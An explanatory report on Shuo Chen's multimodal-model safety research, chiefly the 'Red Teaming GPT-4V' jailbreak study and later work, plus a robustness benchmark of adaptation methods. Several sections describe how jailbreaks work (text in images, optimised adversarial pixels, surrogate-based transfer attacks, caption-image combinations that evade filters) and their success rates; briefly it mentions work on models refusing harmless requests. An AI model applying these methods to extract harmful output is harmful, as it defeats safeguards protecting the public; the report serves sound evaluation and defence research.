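# Shuo Chen's tests of GPT-4V and other multimodal models against jailbreaks

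## Who Shuo Chen is and how multimodal models can be attacked

Shuo Chen is a machine-learning researcher at LMU Munich who studies how multimodal models fail. A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a broken bicycle and ask which part to replace. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to comply with such a request anyway. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do.

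In Chen's best-known safety paper, *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) ran published jailbreak methods against 11 models. They found that GPT-4 and GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, were harder to break than open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Career and collaborators

Chen studied information systems at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, took a master's degree in data science at LMU, and in 2023 began a doctorate at LMU and the engineering company Siemens under Volker Tresp. According to his homepage, he began an internship as an applied scientist at Amazon in Berlin in November 2024. He belongs to the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) and to relAI, a school that LMU runs with the Technical University of Munich (TUM) with funding from the German Academic Exchange Service. TUM's description of the school, *Konrad Zuse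 School of Excellence in reliable AI*, treats safety, security and privacy as prerequisites for using AI in areas of public interest.

Shuo Chen is a common name in the field. The bibliography dblp lists this researcher as *Shuo Chen 0014* and has entries for 14 other people with the same name, including some at Microsoft Research and TikTok. In January 2026, this Chen's entry still gave LMU as the affiliation. Co-authors are the surest way to tell these people apart, and the people this Chen publishes with hardly change.

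Tresp Lab describes a long tradition of work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, and a growing interest in multimodal models. Safety is not the group's main focus. Its 2026 papers, as listed in MCML's *Research Group Volker Tresp*, include work on memory for AI agents, video generation, time series and ways to make language models run faster. The safety work seems to come more from Jindong Gu, who has worked with Philip Torr at Oxford and co-wrote every paper in the table below. Gu's *Invited Talks* include one at LMU in September 2024 on the risks that visual input brings into multimodal models.

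Apart from the papers, Chen's public record consists of a handful of talks and a competition result. *Talks* (Chen, 2025) lists "The Safety Challenge of Multimodal LLMs", from September 2024, and "A Gentle Introduction to Trustworthy Foundation Models", given at a relAI summer school in July 2025. OpenAI ran a public red-teaming contest in 2025 with over 5,900 participants, and MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reported that Chen's team finished in the top 20 of more than 600.

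In machine learning, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, and the last author has usually supervised it. Chen is the first author of four of these eight papers, and Gu is the last author of six.

| Date | Paper | Subject | Chen's place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* | How adapted models cope with damaged images and text | First of 6 |
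| July 2023 | *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering on Vision-Language Foundation Models* | Ways to steer a model through its input | Third of 10 |
| February 2024 | *Stop Reasoning!* | Adversarial images against models that reason step by step | Third of 9 |
| April 2024 | *Red Teaming GPT-4V* | Jailbreaks against 11 models | First of 8 |
| July 2025 | *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* | Pictures and captions that are unsafe only together | Fifth of 9 |
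| October 2025 | *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails* | Safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning | First of 9 |
| October 2025 | *Deep Research Brings Deeper Harm* | Agents that research a question and write a report | First of 10 |
| July 2026 | *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment* | Fewer needless refusals without loss of safety | Second of 5 |

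In the table, an adaptation method is a way to fit a pre-trained model to a task by retraining the whole model or training a small added part. A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. Chen has also published on whether multimodal models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and on how an attacker who knows one AI agent might sway a group of them.

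### How an image gets into a language model

A language model computes on numbers, so software first converts the text into them. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The model processes the whole sequence of vectors and predicts the next token, then repeats this until the answer is complete.

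A multimodal model first passes an image through an image encoder, a separate network that cuts the picture into small squares and computes a vector for each. A small connecting network then converts those vectors into ones of the length and kind that the language model takes. In a lecture, Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University describes this step as aligning image features to the space in which the language model encodes text (Dong, in *On the Trustworthiness of Multimodal Generative AIs*). LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers often use for jailbreak tests, cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 squares, which makes 576 vectors. The image vectors go into the same sequence as the vectors for the user's words, and the language model then handles both in the same way.

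AIS's *Robustness of DeepStack Architecture on Vision–Language Models* (2026), an outline for a master's thesis, describes a newer design used, for example, in Qwen3-VL. The design takes intermediate results from several layers of the image encoder and feeds them into the language model at several depths instead of at a single point. It is not obvious from the design alone whether this makes a model more robust or easier to attack.

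### Why the image is a new way in

Someone who attacks a model through text has to choose from a fixed list of tokens, and a changed word is usually visible. An image gives the attacker far more room, because a picture of the size that LLaVA-1.5 takes holds about 339,000 colour values, and each can be changed by an amount too small for a person to notice. An attacker who has the model's weights can also calculate how to change each value to make a chosen answer more likely. Outsiders cannot do this calculation on a closed model such as GPT-4V, but they can tune the input on an open model, called the surrogate, and then try it on the closed one. This is called a transfer attack, and how often it works has to be tested.

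Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later tested a defence in *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*. They trained a single extra vector, 4,096 numbers in their example, and placed it at the front of the input without changing the model's weights. Across 9 models and 10 datasets, this improved the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If one well-chosen vector can shift what a model refuses, a picture that contributes hundreds of them is a concern. The comparison is loose, since an attacker who works through a picture can only reach vectors that the encoder can produce.

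Safety training is the other half of the problem. Developers commonly build a multimodal model by attaching an image encoder to a language model that has already learned, from text examples, what to refuse. Those refusals may not carry over when the same content arrives as an image. *Beyond Words* tested this by presenting requests as images of text instead of typing them. The models refused less often and the attacks succeeded more often, most of all in languages with less training data, such as Slovenian and Czech (*Beyond Words* (2025)). The models could evidently read the text in the images, since they complied with the requests, but reading it there was less likely to lead to a refusal.

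The picture doesn't have to contain the request. In their benchmark *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu, Gu and colleagues found that simple images related to the subject of a query could easily compromise multimodal models.

Harmful answers can also occur without an attacker, when the text is harmless but the picture, or its combination with the text, creates a problem. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a user who asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", alongside a photograph of a person with a visible limb difference. An answer based on the text alone could easily be hurtful. In another case, the model recognizes that the scene is a challenge to eat a large number of burgers within 24 hours, but still writes a promotional slogan for it. The paper distinguishes between these failures, which seems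 right. Better vision might fix the first, where the model overlooks what matters in the picture, but it would not fix the second, where the model understands the scene and fails to draw the right conclusion from it.

Text and images that are safe separately can also be unsafe together when a model generates pictures instead of reading them. In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) asked nine image generators for pictures containing this kind of unsafe combination. All nine produced such content, at rates from around 10% to 70%. Filters that examined only the words or only the picture did not stop it, as one would expect if each is safe alone. A recent survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), includes "fused safety risks" as a class in its taxonomy, alongside compromised integration and misalignment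 between the modalities.

Adding an image does not always make a model less safe. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) compared conversations in which the warning signs were in an image with versions that conveyed the same risks only in words. The models included LLaVA-7B, the much larger LLaMA-3.2-90B-Vision and Claude Opus 4.5. The stronger models showed more awareness of the risk when they had the image, and the paper suggests that they use it to respond more cautiously. This is consistent with the results on images of text, because *MTMCS-Bench* used images that reveal a danger, while an attacker picks images that hide one. The findings suggest that the safety gap between text and images comes from how developers train a model, and that they can narrow it.

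### Jailbreaks, adversarial images and ordinary damage

People use "attack" and "robustness" loosely for several different failures, and results about one say little about the others.

A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In a mild example, a model refuses when a pupil types a request for a cruel poem about a classmate, but writes the poem when the pupil submits a photo of a handwritten note with the same request. The model has failed by complying, even if it read the note perfectly and made no factual mistake. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the model's reply as a successful jailbreak. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another model, and a lenient judge will produce a higher rate from the same replies.

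An adversarial image is an image altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model responds wrongly. For example, someone might change the pixels of a cat photograph so that it looks the same to people but the model says it shows a dog. Researchers measure the effect by comparing the model's accuracy on the altered images with its accuracy on the originals. No safety rule is at stake in this kind of error, and the model should not have refused to answer.

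The two probably get mixed up because their techniques overlap. The same kind of pixel change can be used to get a wrong answer or a forbidden one. In a contest at a workshop of ICML (2024), a machine-learning conference, entrants attacked LLaVA-1.5 by altering the image, the text or both, while keeping the altered version more than 0.9 similar to the original. The organisers scored lost accuracy on questions about helpfulness and honesty separately from the drop in safe replies to questions about harm. Separate scores are sensible because a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

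Ordinary damage to an input, such as blur, poor light, compression or typing errors, happens by accident in everyday use. For example, a passenger takes a shaky photo of a bus timetable and types "wehn is the next bsu", and the model reads 14:10 as 14:40. An attacker creates an adversarial change by searching for what would harm the model's performance most, so a model may cope with heavy blur and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

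Researchers usually measure a model's resistance to everyday damage by its relative robustness, which is its performance on damaged inputs divided by its performance on clean ones. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly on clear photographs and 60% on blurred ones, its relative robustness is 60/80, or 0.75. A model that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.9, although it answers fewer questions correctly in both conditions. The ratio describes only how well performance holds up, so a reader choosing a model for blurred photographs also needs the raw scores.

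## The GPT-4V jailbreak test

By early 2024, researchers had published dozens of ways to jailbreak language models. Each group tended to use its own questions and definition of success, and hardly anyone had tried the image-based methods on a commercial model. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen and colleagues tested 32 of these methods on the same set of questions. OpenAI shut off the preview version of GPT-4V they had used in December 2024, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test on it.

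### Questions, attacks and models

The set contains 1,445 harmful questions, which Chen and colleagues gathered from earlier datasets and from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. They sorted the questions into 11 categories based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. Criminal planning accounts for 613 questions, violence and hate for 254, and sexual content for 242, while misinformation has only 9 and privacy 8. The three largest categories hold 77% of the questions, so an overall success rate mostly reflects those three. Another 150 questions ask for health, financial or legal advice, and it is debatable whether answering them does any harm.

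Of the 32 methods, 29 work through text, and people wrote 27 of those by hand. Some of the handwritten methods wrap the question in a template, such as a role-play, and others transform it, for example by encoding it. The other two text methods, GCG and AutoDAN, search automatically. GCG adds a string of tokens after the question and adjusts it until a compliant reply becomes likely. AutoDAN starts from a handwritten template and rewrites parts of it, so the result stays readable.

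Three methods attack the model through the image. FigStep, a typographic method, puts the harmful request in a picture as text and keeps the typed message harmless. VisualAdv and ImageHijacks optimise the pixels of a picture and leave the harmful question in plain text beside it.

The automatic text methods and the optimised images are transfer attacks. The surrogates were three small open models (Guanaco, Llama 2 and Vicuna) for the text and a fourth, MiniGPT-4, for the images. Chen's team tested five text-only models, including GPT-4, and six multimodal models, including GPT-4V. The paper's paragraph on models swaps the labels GPT-4 and GPT-4V and counts six open multimodal models instead of five. The list in its appendix is correct on both points.

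### The two judges

Written as a formula, the attack success rate is

ASR = (f(r₁) + f(r₂) + … + f(r_N)) / N

where N is the number of questions, rᵢ is the model's reply to question i, and f is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues used two different judges for f. One is a search for about a hundred phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot", which counts the attack as successful if none of them appears. The other is Llama Guard, an open model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

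The two judges gave very different success rates. When Chen and colleagues typed the harmful questions into Fuyu, an open multimodal model, with no attack, the success rate was 99.93% judged by refusal words and 8.66% judged by Llama Guard. For GPT-4V, the rates were 9.11% and 0.00%.

Refusal-word matching can't distinguish a harmful answer from a useless one. A reply that rambles, misreads the question or changes the subject counts as a successful jailbreak if it contains no listed phrase. Under one hand-written method, GPT-4 avoided the listed phrases in 98.85% of its replies, yet Llama Guard classified none of them as harmful.

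The search also counts some compliant replies as refusals, because a model can apologise and then comply, and because the list includes ordinary phrases such as "As an" and "I must". Under another hand-written method, Llama Guard flagged 26.72% of Llama 2's replies as unsafe, but only 19.90% of the replies contained no refusal phrases. At least 6.8% of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase and were still flagged as unsafe.

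Llama Guard is the better of the two judges, but it checks whether a reply is unsafe, not whether it would help anyone do harm. It can miss a harmful reply in a form it processes poorly, such as encoded text, and flag a lurid reply that contains nothing usable. The paper reports no comparison of either judge with human ratings. The results below are from Llama Guard unless stated otherwise.

### Results

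| Model | Language model inside | No attack | FigStep | VisualAdv | ImageHijacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna | 9.68% | 35.99% | 34.08% | 36.74% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna | 17.93% | 25.90% | 15.75% | 17.11% |
| CogVLM | Vicuna | 6.95% | 16.36% | 9.68% | 8.38% |
| Fuyu | Its own | 8.66% | 34.90% | 6.75% | 6.27% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-Chat | 2.39% | 14.52% | 2.45% | 2.86% |
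| GPT-4V | GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

GPT-4V differed most clearly from the open models under FigStep, which raised the rate of harmful replies on every open model but reached only 0.07% on GPT-4V, or about one reply. The optimised images worked well on MiniGPT-4, the model on which Chen and colleagues tuned them. On the other four open models, they changed the rate by less than three percentage points, and in four of the eight cases the model gave fewer harmful replies than with no attack. GPT-4V's rate of zero in both tests with these images is therefore weak evidence that it is unusually resistant.

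The text attack AutoDAN had a success rate of 57.06% on Vicuna but at most 0.07% on GPT-4, lower than the 0.68% GPT-4 scored with no attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to refuse the well-known templates that AutoDAN starts from. Their appendix supports this explanation, since the three hand-written methods that worked best on Vicuna, at 59% to 65%, all scored 0.00% on GPT-4.

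GPT-4's defence was still imperfect. The main text cites GCG's 2.39% success rate, but seven hand-written methods did better, including one in the appendix that reached 5.06%. That method stayed below 1% on all four open text models, probably because they couldn't follow it, so a low success rate is not always a sign of good safety training.

Whether GPT-4 or Llama 2 resisted jailbreaks better depended on the attack. GCG succeeded at most 0.61% of the time on Llama 2, against 2.39% on GPT-4. But AutoDAN succeeded 11.04% of the time on Llama 2, and one hand-written method succeeded 26.72% of the time, compared with 0.00% on GPT-4.

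### How much a zero proves

A result of 0.00% in 1,445 tries is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%, at 95% confidence. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each question, the chance of no successes in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,445, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.2%. This limit applies only to these attacks on questions like these, not to new methods. The calculation also assumes independent tries, and similar questions are not fully independent.

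The limit may also be too low, because GPT-4V probably didn't face all the questions every time. The paper doesn't state this, and it is inferred from the rounding. When replies were judged by refusal words, the three versions of ImageHijacks scored 6.38%, 8.20% and 3.87% on GPT-4V. No whole number of replies out of 1,445 gives any of these percentages, but 28, 36 and 17 out of 439 give all three. With 439 questions, the limit rises to about 0.7%.

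GPT-4's results for the hand-written methods move in steps of 0.23%, which suggests about 435 questions, so the 5.06% rate would be 22 replies. One version of VisualAdv has a rate of 0.05% on GPT-4V, which is impossible with 1,445 questions because a single reply would be 0.07%. The open models' figures seem to come from 1,467 questions. None of this casts doubt on a gap as wide as the one between 0.07% and 35.99%, but differences of a fraction of a percentage point are not worth interpreting.

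### The paper's explanations

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difference between open models to the safety training of their underlying language models. This seems right for text. Without any attack, Llama 2, which Meta had trained for safety, gave harmful replies to 0.07% of the questions, compared with 10.97% for Vicuna and 32.72% for Guanaco, neither of which had comparable training.

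The evidence is weaker for images. The paper contrasts MiniGPT-4, which uses Vicuna, with Qwen-VL-Chat, whose language model was trained on safety data. But LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM also use Vicuna, and CogVLM's FigStep rate is within two points of Qwen-VL-Chat's. The three Vicuna models' rates range from 16.36% to 35.99%, so something other than the language model must matter a lot. It could be how each developer trained the model to use images, but this test can't confirm that.

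The paper also points out that VisualAdv and ImageHijacks leave the harmful question in the typed text, so GPT-4V could recognise it and refuse. That is probably true, but it can't be the full explanation, because FigStep keeps the question out of the typed text and also failed. A simpler explanation for VisualAdv and ImageHijacks is that their optimised images don't transfer to GPT-4V. Outside testers also can't tell whether GPT-4V itself refused or a separate OpenAI filter blocked the prompt before it reached the model.

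### Whether image jailbreaks transfer

A much larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), soon supported the simpler explanation. It tested more than 40 open multimodal models. Images optimised against one model always jailbroke that model but almost never jailbroke another. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on the rest. It made no difference whether the models shared an image encoder or a language model, or whether the language model had been safety-trained.

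The exceptions were pairs of nearly identical models. When two models differed only in some extra training data, attacking one raised harmfulness scores on the other from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Attackers rarely have a near-copy of a closed commercial model, so this kind of attack is mostly a concern for open models and their variants.

This was puzzling, because text jailbreaks do transfer between language models, and adversarial images transfer between ordinary image classifiers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed that an attack transfers when it changes the data that models share, and usually fails when it changes a model's internal representation of the data.

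Their simplest case is a network whose output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal representation of the input x, a list of H numbers, and w is a list of weights. A second network can compute exactly the same outputs with a rotated representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and correspondingly rotated weights, Qᵀw. Any change to x then affects both outputs equally. But adding a vector δ to the representation changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the vector of its size that most increases the first output, adding δ is as likely to decrease the second output as to increase it. The average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, or a little over 1% for H = 4,096.

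Gupta and colleagues argue that language models all share text as input, whereas images reach the language model as vectors that each multimodal model has learned to use in its own way. In their experiments, text strings tuned on two multimodal models succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time on 14 others. Image attacks transferred only between models with closely aligned representations, which is consistent with the earlier study's results on near-copies.

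A weakness of the argument is that the pixels are shared data too. It works only if one treats the picture as a change inside the language model, which Gupta and colleagues say is most natural for designs that join a separate image encoder to a language model.

Transfer is not always poor. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) reported an average success rate of 32.26% for their attack on three small commercial models, compared with 20.00% with no attack, after removing the most harmful questions. VisualAdv, the method from the GPT-4V test, averaged 11.48% on the same questions, again doing worse than no attack.

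### Newer models

FigStep, the image method that worked best across the open models in 2024, still succeeds much more often on some models than on others. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured success rates of 4.20% on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 15.80% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 28% to 51% on five open models. The questions and the definition of success differ from those in the 2024 tests, so these figures don't show that GPT-5 is weaker than GPT-4V was. Jia and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it was harmful, matched the request and contained some detail.

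Other image methods did better than FigStep on the commercial models, with success rates of up to 15.27% on GPT-5 and 50.67% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that resists one type of image attack may be vulnerable to another. Chen's test included only three types.

In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the parts of an attack separately. They combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of accompanying picture and two ways of delivering the instruction (as typed text or as an image of text), for a total of 16,320 tests on each of 16 models. The average attack success rate was 2.17% for GPT-5, 8.96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30.50% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 also judged the replies, including its own, so its first place deserves some caution.

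Closed and open models no longer divide as neatly as they did in 2024. Wang and colleagues accessed GLM-4.6V, the weakest of the 16 models, through its provider, while Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, scored 19.84%, better than Gemini 3 Flash. The companies behind the best-known models have all released stronger ones since, so none of these rates describes the strongest models at the end of 2026.

Instructions in images succeeded less often than typed ones, at 40.59% against 50.70%. Misreading explains little of this gap, which was still 42.34% to 50.89% after Wang and colleagues excluded replies in which a model had misunderstood the request. Perhaps developers have learned to train against typographic attacks, though the effect varied widely between models. Blank, noisy or unrelated pictures added at most 2.19 points to the success rate, while pictures that gave the request a context or made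 it seem authoritative added between 8 and 13.

Open models can still be easy targets. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports attack success rates of 38.0% and 28.5% for the smaller and larger versions of a new open model on *MM-SafetyBench*, which Gu co-wrote. According to the report, the main defence against misuse is the models' limited ability, rather than their safety training.

### When neither part looks harmful

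Almost every request in the GPT-4V test is recognisably harmful once a model has read it. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Chen's later study with Liu and colleagues, tests image generators on 1,400 prompts that are not recognisably harmful in this way, because the picture and its caption are unsafe only when combined.

Safe Latent Diffusion, an open generator designed for safety, did best of the nine, with unsafe pictures in 7.4% of cases. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 reached 68.2%, close to the highest rate of 69.1%. That figure covers only the roughly 77% of pictures that OpenAI's own filter let through, so about 52% of all the prompts ended in an unsafe picture. OpenAI's chat model refused nearly everything in one test, yet its image generator was among the least safe in another. The systems and tasks are different, but a good score on openly harmful requests clearly doesn't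 guarantee a good score on requests of this kind.

Image generators that spell better tend to produce more unsafe combinations of image and caption, because the caption has to be legible for the combination to be unsafe. DALL·E 3 got parts of the caption right about half the time. Safe Latent Diffusion did so only 3.3% of the time, which probably explains much of its good result.

The text filters that failed to stop these pictures were barely more accurate than no filter. Four-fifths of the prompts in that comparison were safe, so a filter that blocks nothing is right 80% of the time, and the best text filter reached 80.3% in its best category. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge and checked its labels against people's, which matched on 74.3% of 482 pictures. That is accurate enough to tell 7% from 69%, but not to rank generators that are a few points apart.

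Newer filters for multimodal models examine the question, the image and the reply together. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.909 for its 8-billion-parameter filter across eight benchmarks, compared with 0.835 for GPT-5.1 used as a filter. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The paper also warns that filters trained on known jailbreak templates score close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, so a high average can hide overfitting to those templates. The same effect may partly explain GPT-4's zeros against the best-known hand-written methods.

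## How adapted models cope with damaged images and text

Before the jailbreak work, Chen studied how well pre-trained multimodal models that have been adapted to a particular task handle ordinary, non-adversarial damage to their inputs, such as blurred photographs and mistyped questions. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 adaptation methods and measured how much of their performance the models kept.

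### Four ways to adapt a model

The 11 methods belong to four families. Full fine-tuning continues training on data for the new task and updates every parameter.

To use a soft prompt, the developer puts p extra vectors, P, in front of the input and trains only those, leaving the whole model frozen. If the input is a matrix X with n rows, one per token, the model receives [P; X], which has p + n rows. The single vector that Yu, Chen and colleagues later used to adjust refusals was in effect a soft prompt of length one.

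LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a correction to them. In place of a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. If d and k are both 768 and r is 8, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The price is that BA has rank r at most, so the correction can't be just any matrix.

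Adapters are small networks that the developer inserts into the frozen model. Each one compresses a layer's vector x with a matrix D, applies a non-linear function σ, expands the result with a matrix U and adds the original vector back:

h = U σ(D x) + x

Training changes only D and U. One variant, Compacter, builds these matrices from smaller ones to save parameters. Another, Hyperformer, uses one shared network to generate the adapter weights for every task and layer.

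Chen and colleagues adapted the model to several tasks and varied how much the tasks shared. A "single" adapter serves all tasks, "multiple" adapters serve one task each, and a half-shared adapter shares either D or U across tasks. Counting each version separately, there are six adapter methods, two LoRA methods, two soft-prompt methods, and full fine-tuning.

### The test

The main model was CLIP-BART, which joins the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to BART, a small language model from 2019. Six of the methods also ran on CLIP-T5, which uses a different language model. The four datasets tested the models on answering questions about pictures (VQAv2 and GQA), judging whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs (NLVR²), and writing captions (MSCOCO).

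The tests used 20 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression. Nineteen had five levels of severity and the other was a blank white picture, for a total of 96 versions. There were also 35 kinds of text damage, such as wrong characters, missing nouns, and translation into another language and back, with 87 versions in total. Image damage was applied to four datasets and text damage to three, since captioning has no question to damage, which gave seven test sets.

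The measure was relative robustness (RR), the score on damaged inputs divided by the score on clean ones. The main results use the highest severity level.

On clean VQAv2 data, the fully fine-tuned model answered 66.75% of questions correctly, and the model with a single adapter answered 65.35%. When the text was damaged, the fully fine-tuned model kept 73.65% of its clean accuracy, for a score of about 49.2%. The adapter model kept 77.64%, for a score of about 50.7%. The adapter model was therefore more accurate on damaged questions, with only 4.18% as many trained parameters.

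### Which methods held up

| Method | Parameters trained | VQAv2, clean accuracy | RR, images | RR, text | GQA, clean accuracy | RR, images | RR, text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 66.75% | 84.86% | 73.65% | 55.04% | 89.20% | 66.92% |
| Single adapter | 4.18% | 65.35% | 85.76% | 77.64% | 54.14% | 82.49% | 67.47% |
| Hyperformer | 5.79% | 65.38% | 85.38% | 75.06% | 52.52% | 90.05% | 70.30% |
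| Single Compacter | 2.70% | 64.47% | 85.47% | 77.17% | 52.90% | 82.62% | 67.90% |
| Multiple Compacters | 7.05% | 64.91% | 85.65% | 77.10% | 52.75% | 88.89% | 67.39% |

The adapter's advantage disappears on GQA when the images are damaged. Full fine-tuning kept 89.20% of its score, for an accuracy of about 49.1%, while the single adapter kept 82.49%, for about 44.7%. Single LoRA and the single Compacter were just as weak, and the versions with one module per task did better. Chen and colleagues suspect that sharing a module with other tasks harms performance on GQA. That may be right for images, but when the text was damaged, the single adapter and single Compacter did slightly better than their versions with one module per task.

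On GQA, Multiple LoRA had the best relative robustness to damaged images, at 91.15%, but its accuracy fell from 52.05% to 47.4%, which was lower than full fine-tuning's accuracy on damaged images. Hyperformer had the best relative robustness to damaged text, where its accuracy was about 37%, the same as full fine-tuning's.

Damaging the text lowered performance more than damaging the images on all three datasets that had both. Character-level errors were the most harmful text damage, probably because a misspelt word splits into different tokens from the correct one. Zoom blur was the most harmful image damage. Performance fell further when Chen and colleagues damaged both inputs at once.

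I would not treat this as a general law, because there is no common scale for comparing the severity of blur with that of typing errors. Captioning, which depends entirely on the picture, kept only 68% to 70% of its score when images were damaged.

As Chen and colleagues raised the share of training data from 20% to 100%, the models' clean scores rose but their relative robustness tended to fall. Part of this fall could come from how the ratio is calculated. If more data lifted clean accuracy from 50% to 60% and damaged accuracy from 40% to 46%, relative robustness would fall from 0.80 to 0.77, even though the model answered more damaged questions correctly. Adding trainable parameters didn't reliably improve relative robustness either, and sometimes lowered it on GQA.

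Relative robustness varied by about 20 percentage points between kinds of text damage on VQAv2 and GQA, against about 5 for image damage on VQAv2. An average over text damage therefore combines errors that hardly matter with errors that ruin the answer. Because the methods were tested on the same damage, this spread isn't a margin of error for comparing two of them, but it also doesn't show whether a lead of 1.6 points would survive retraining the models. In a further test on clinicians' questions about radiology images, which the models had never seen, full fine-tuning did poorly on CLIP-BART but came second on CLIP-T5, so the ranking of methods also depends on the model.

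### Blank pictures

When a blank white image replaced the photograph, the adapted models still kept more than half their score on VQAv2, GQA and NLVR². They did worst on captioning, as expected, since a caption describes the image. Chen and colleagues concluded that many questions can be answered without the image and that language matters more than vision in these tasks, which would also explain why damaging the text lowers scores more.

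The result means little for NLVR², where every answer is either true or false. Guessing gets about 50%, which is already 68% of full fine-tuning's clean score of 73.01%. The high score from guessing also helps explain why NLVR² looked like the most robust dataset. VQAv2 and GQA are better evidence, though they also contain many yes-or-no questions. A high score with no picture shows that the questions are easy to guess, but the model may still use the picture when it has one.

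Chen's work on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, separates these two possibilities. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023; published at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2025), Chen, Han and colleagues gave models examples that each contained a picture, a question and an answer, then asked about a new picture. Blanking or removing the pictures in the examples barely changed the results. Removing the new picture cut question-answering scores by up to 50% and captioning scores by nearly 100%. The models therefore used the new picture but made little use of those in the examples.

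Performance depended heavily on the text of the examples. Replacing the answers with random words brought it close to zero, but replacing them with wrong answers taken from other instances of the same question did little harm. If the question is "How many books are there?", an example that wrongly answers "5" still shows that the answer should be a number.

The design of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS may be part of the cause. In the layers that bring in visual information, each piece of text can draw only on the last picture before it, so information from earlier pictures has to travel through the text of the examples. When Chen and colleagues masked the example pictures, the model's internal state in its last layer stayed about 90% similar. But Qwen-VL, which lacks this design, behaved similarly, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

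In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) found the same reliance on text. They also found that choosing examples by their similarity to the new picture did no better than a majority vote over the examples' answers.

### Newer models

The versions of BART and T5 used here each have fewer than 250 million parameters, so the benchmark's findings may not hold for much larger models. Its authors name the small number of models as the main limitation.

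Later results partly support the finding that these models rely on text. In *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-VL on VQAv2. It scored 78.6% with no examples, 78.7% with text-only examples and 79.1% with examples that also included images. These similar scores don't show that the model can't learn from example images, because VQAv2 doesn't require it to.

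Chen and colleagues built seven tasks meant to require learning from examples that include pictures. In one, the model must infer from the examples that it should multiply the two numbers that a clock's hands point to. Adding the pictures to the examples raised Qwen2-VL's average from 41.00% to 77.67%. Two other open models gained less, with Idefics3 rising from 29.05% to 41.95% and Phi-3.5-Vision from 27.86% to 44.62%. The Sudoku task did not meet the aim, since Qwen2-VL solved 88% of the puzzles without any examples.

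Training also partly corrected the neglect of pictures. When Chen and colleagues trained about 160 parameters that adjust how much the model's first layer attends to each picture, Qwen2-VL's average rose to 83.00%, compared with 80.24% for LoRA with a similar number of parameters.

The closest follow-up on image and text damage is *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, by Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026). Following the 2023 benchmark, they damaged GQA's pictures with noise and its questions with character errors. They tested SmolVLM and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 models with 256 million to 8 billion parameters. Mild image damage sometimes didn't lower scores, and scores were occasionally higher than on clean pictures.

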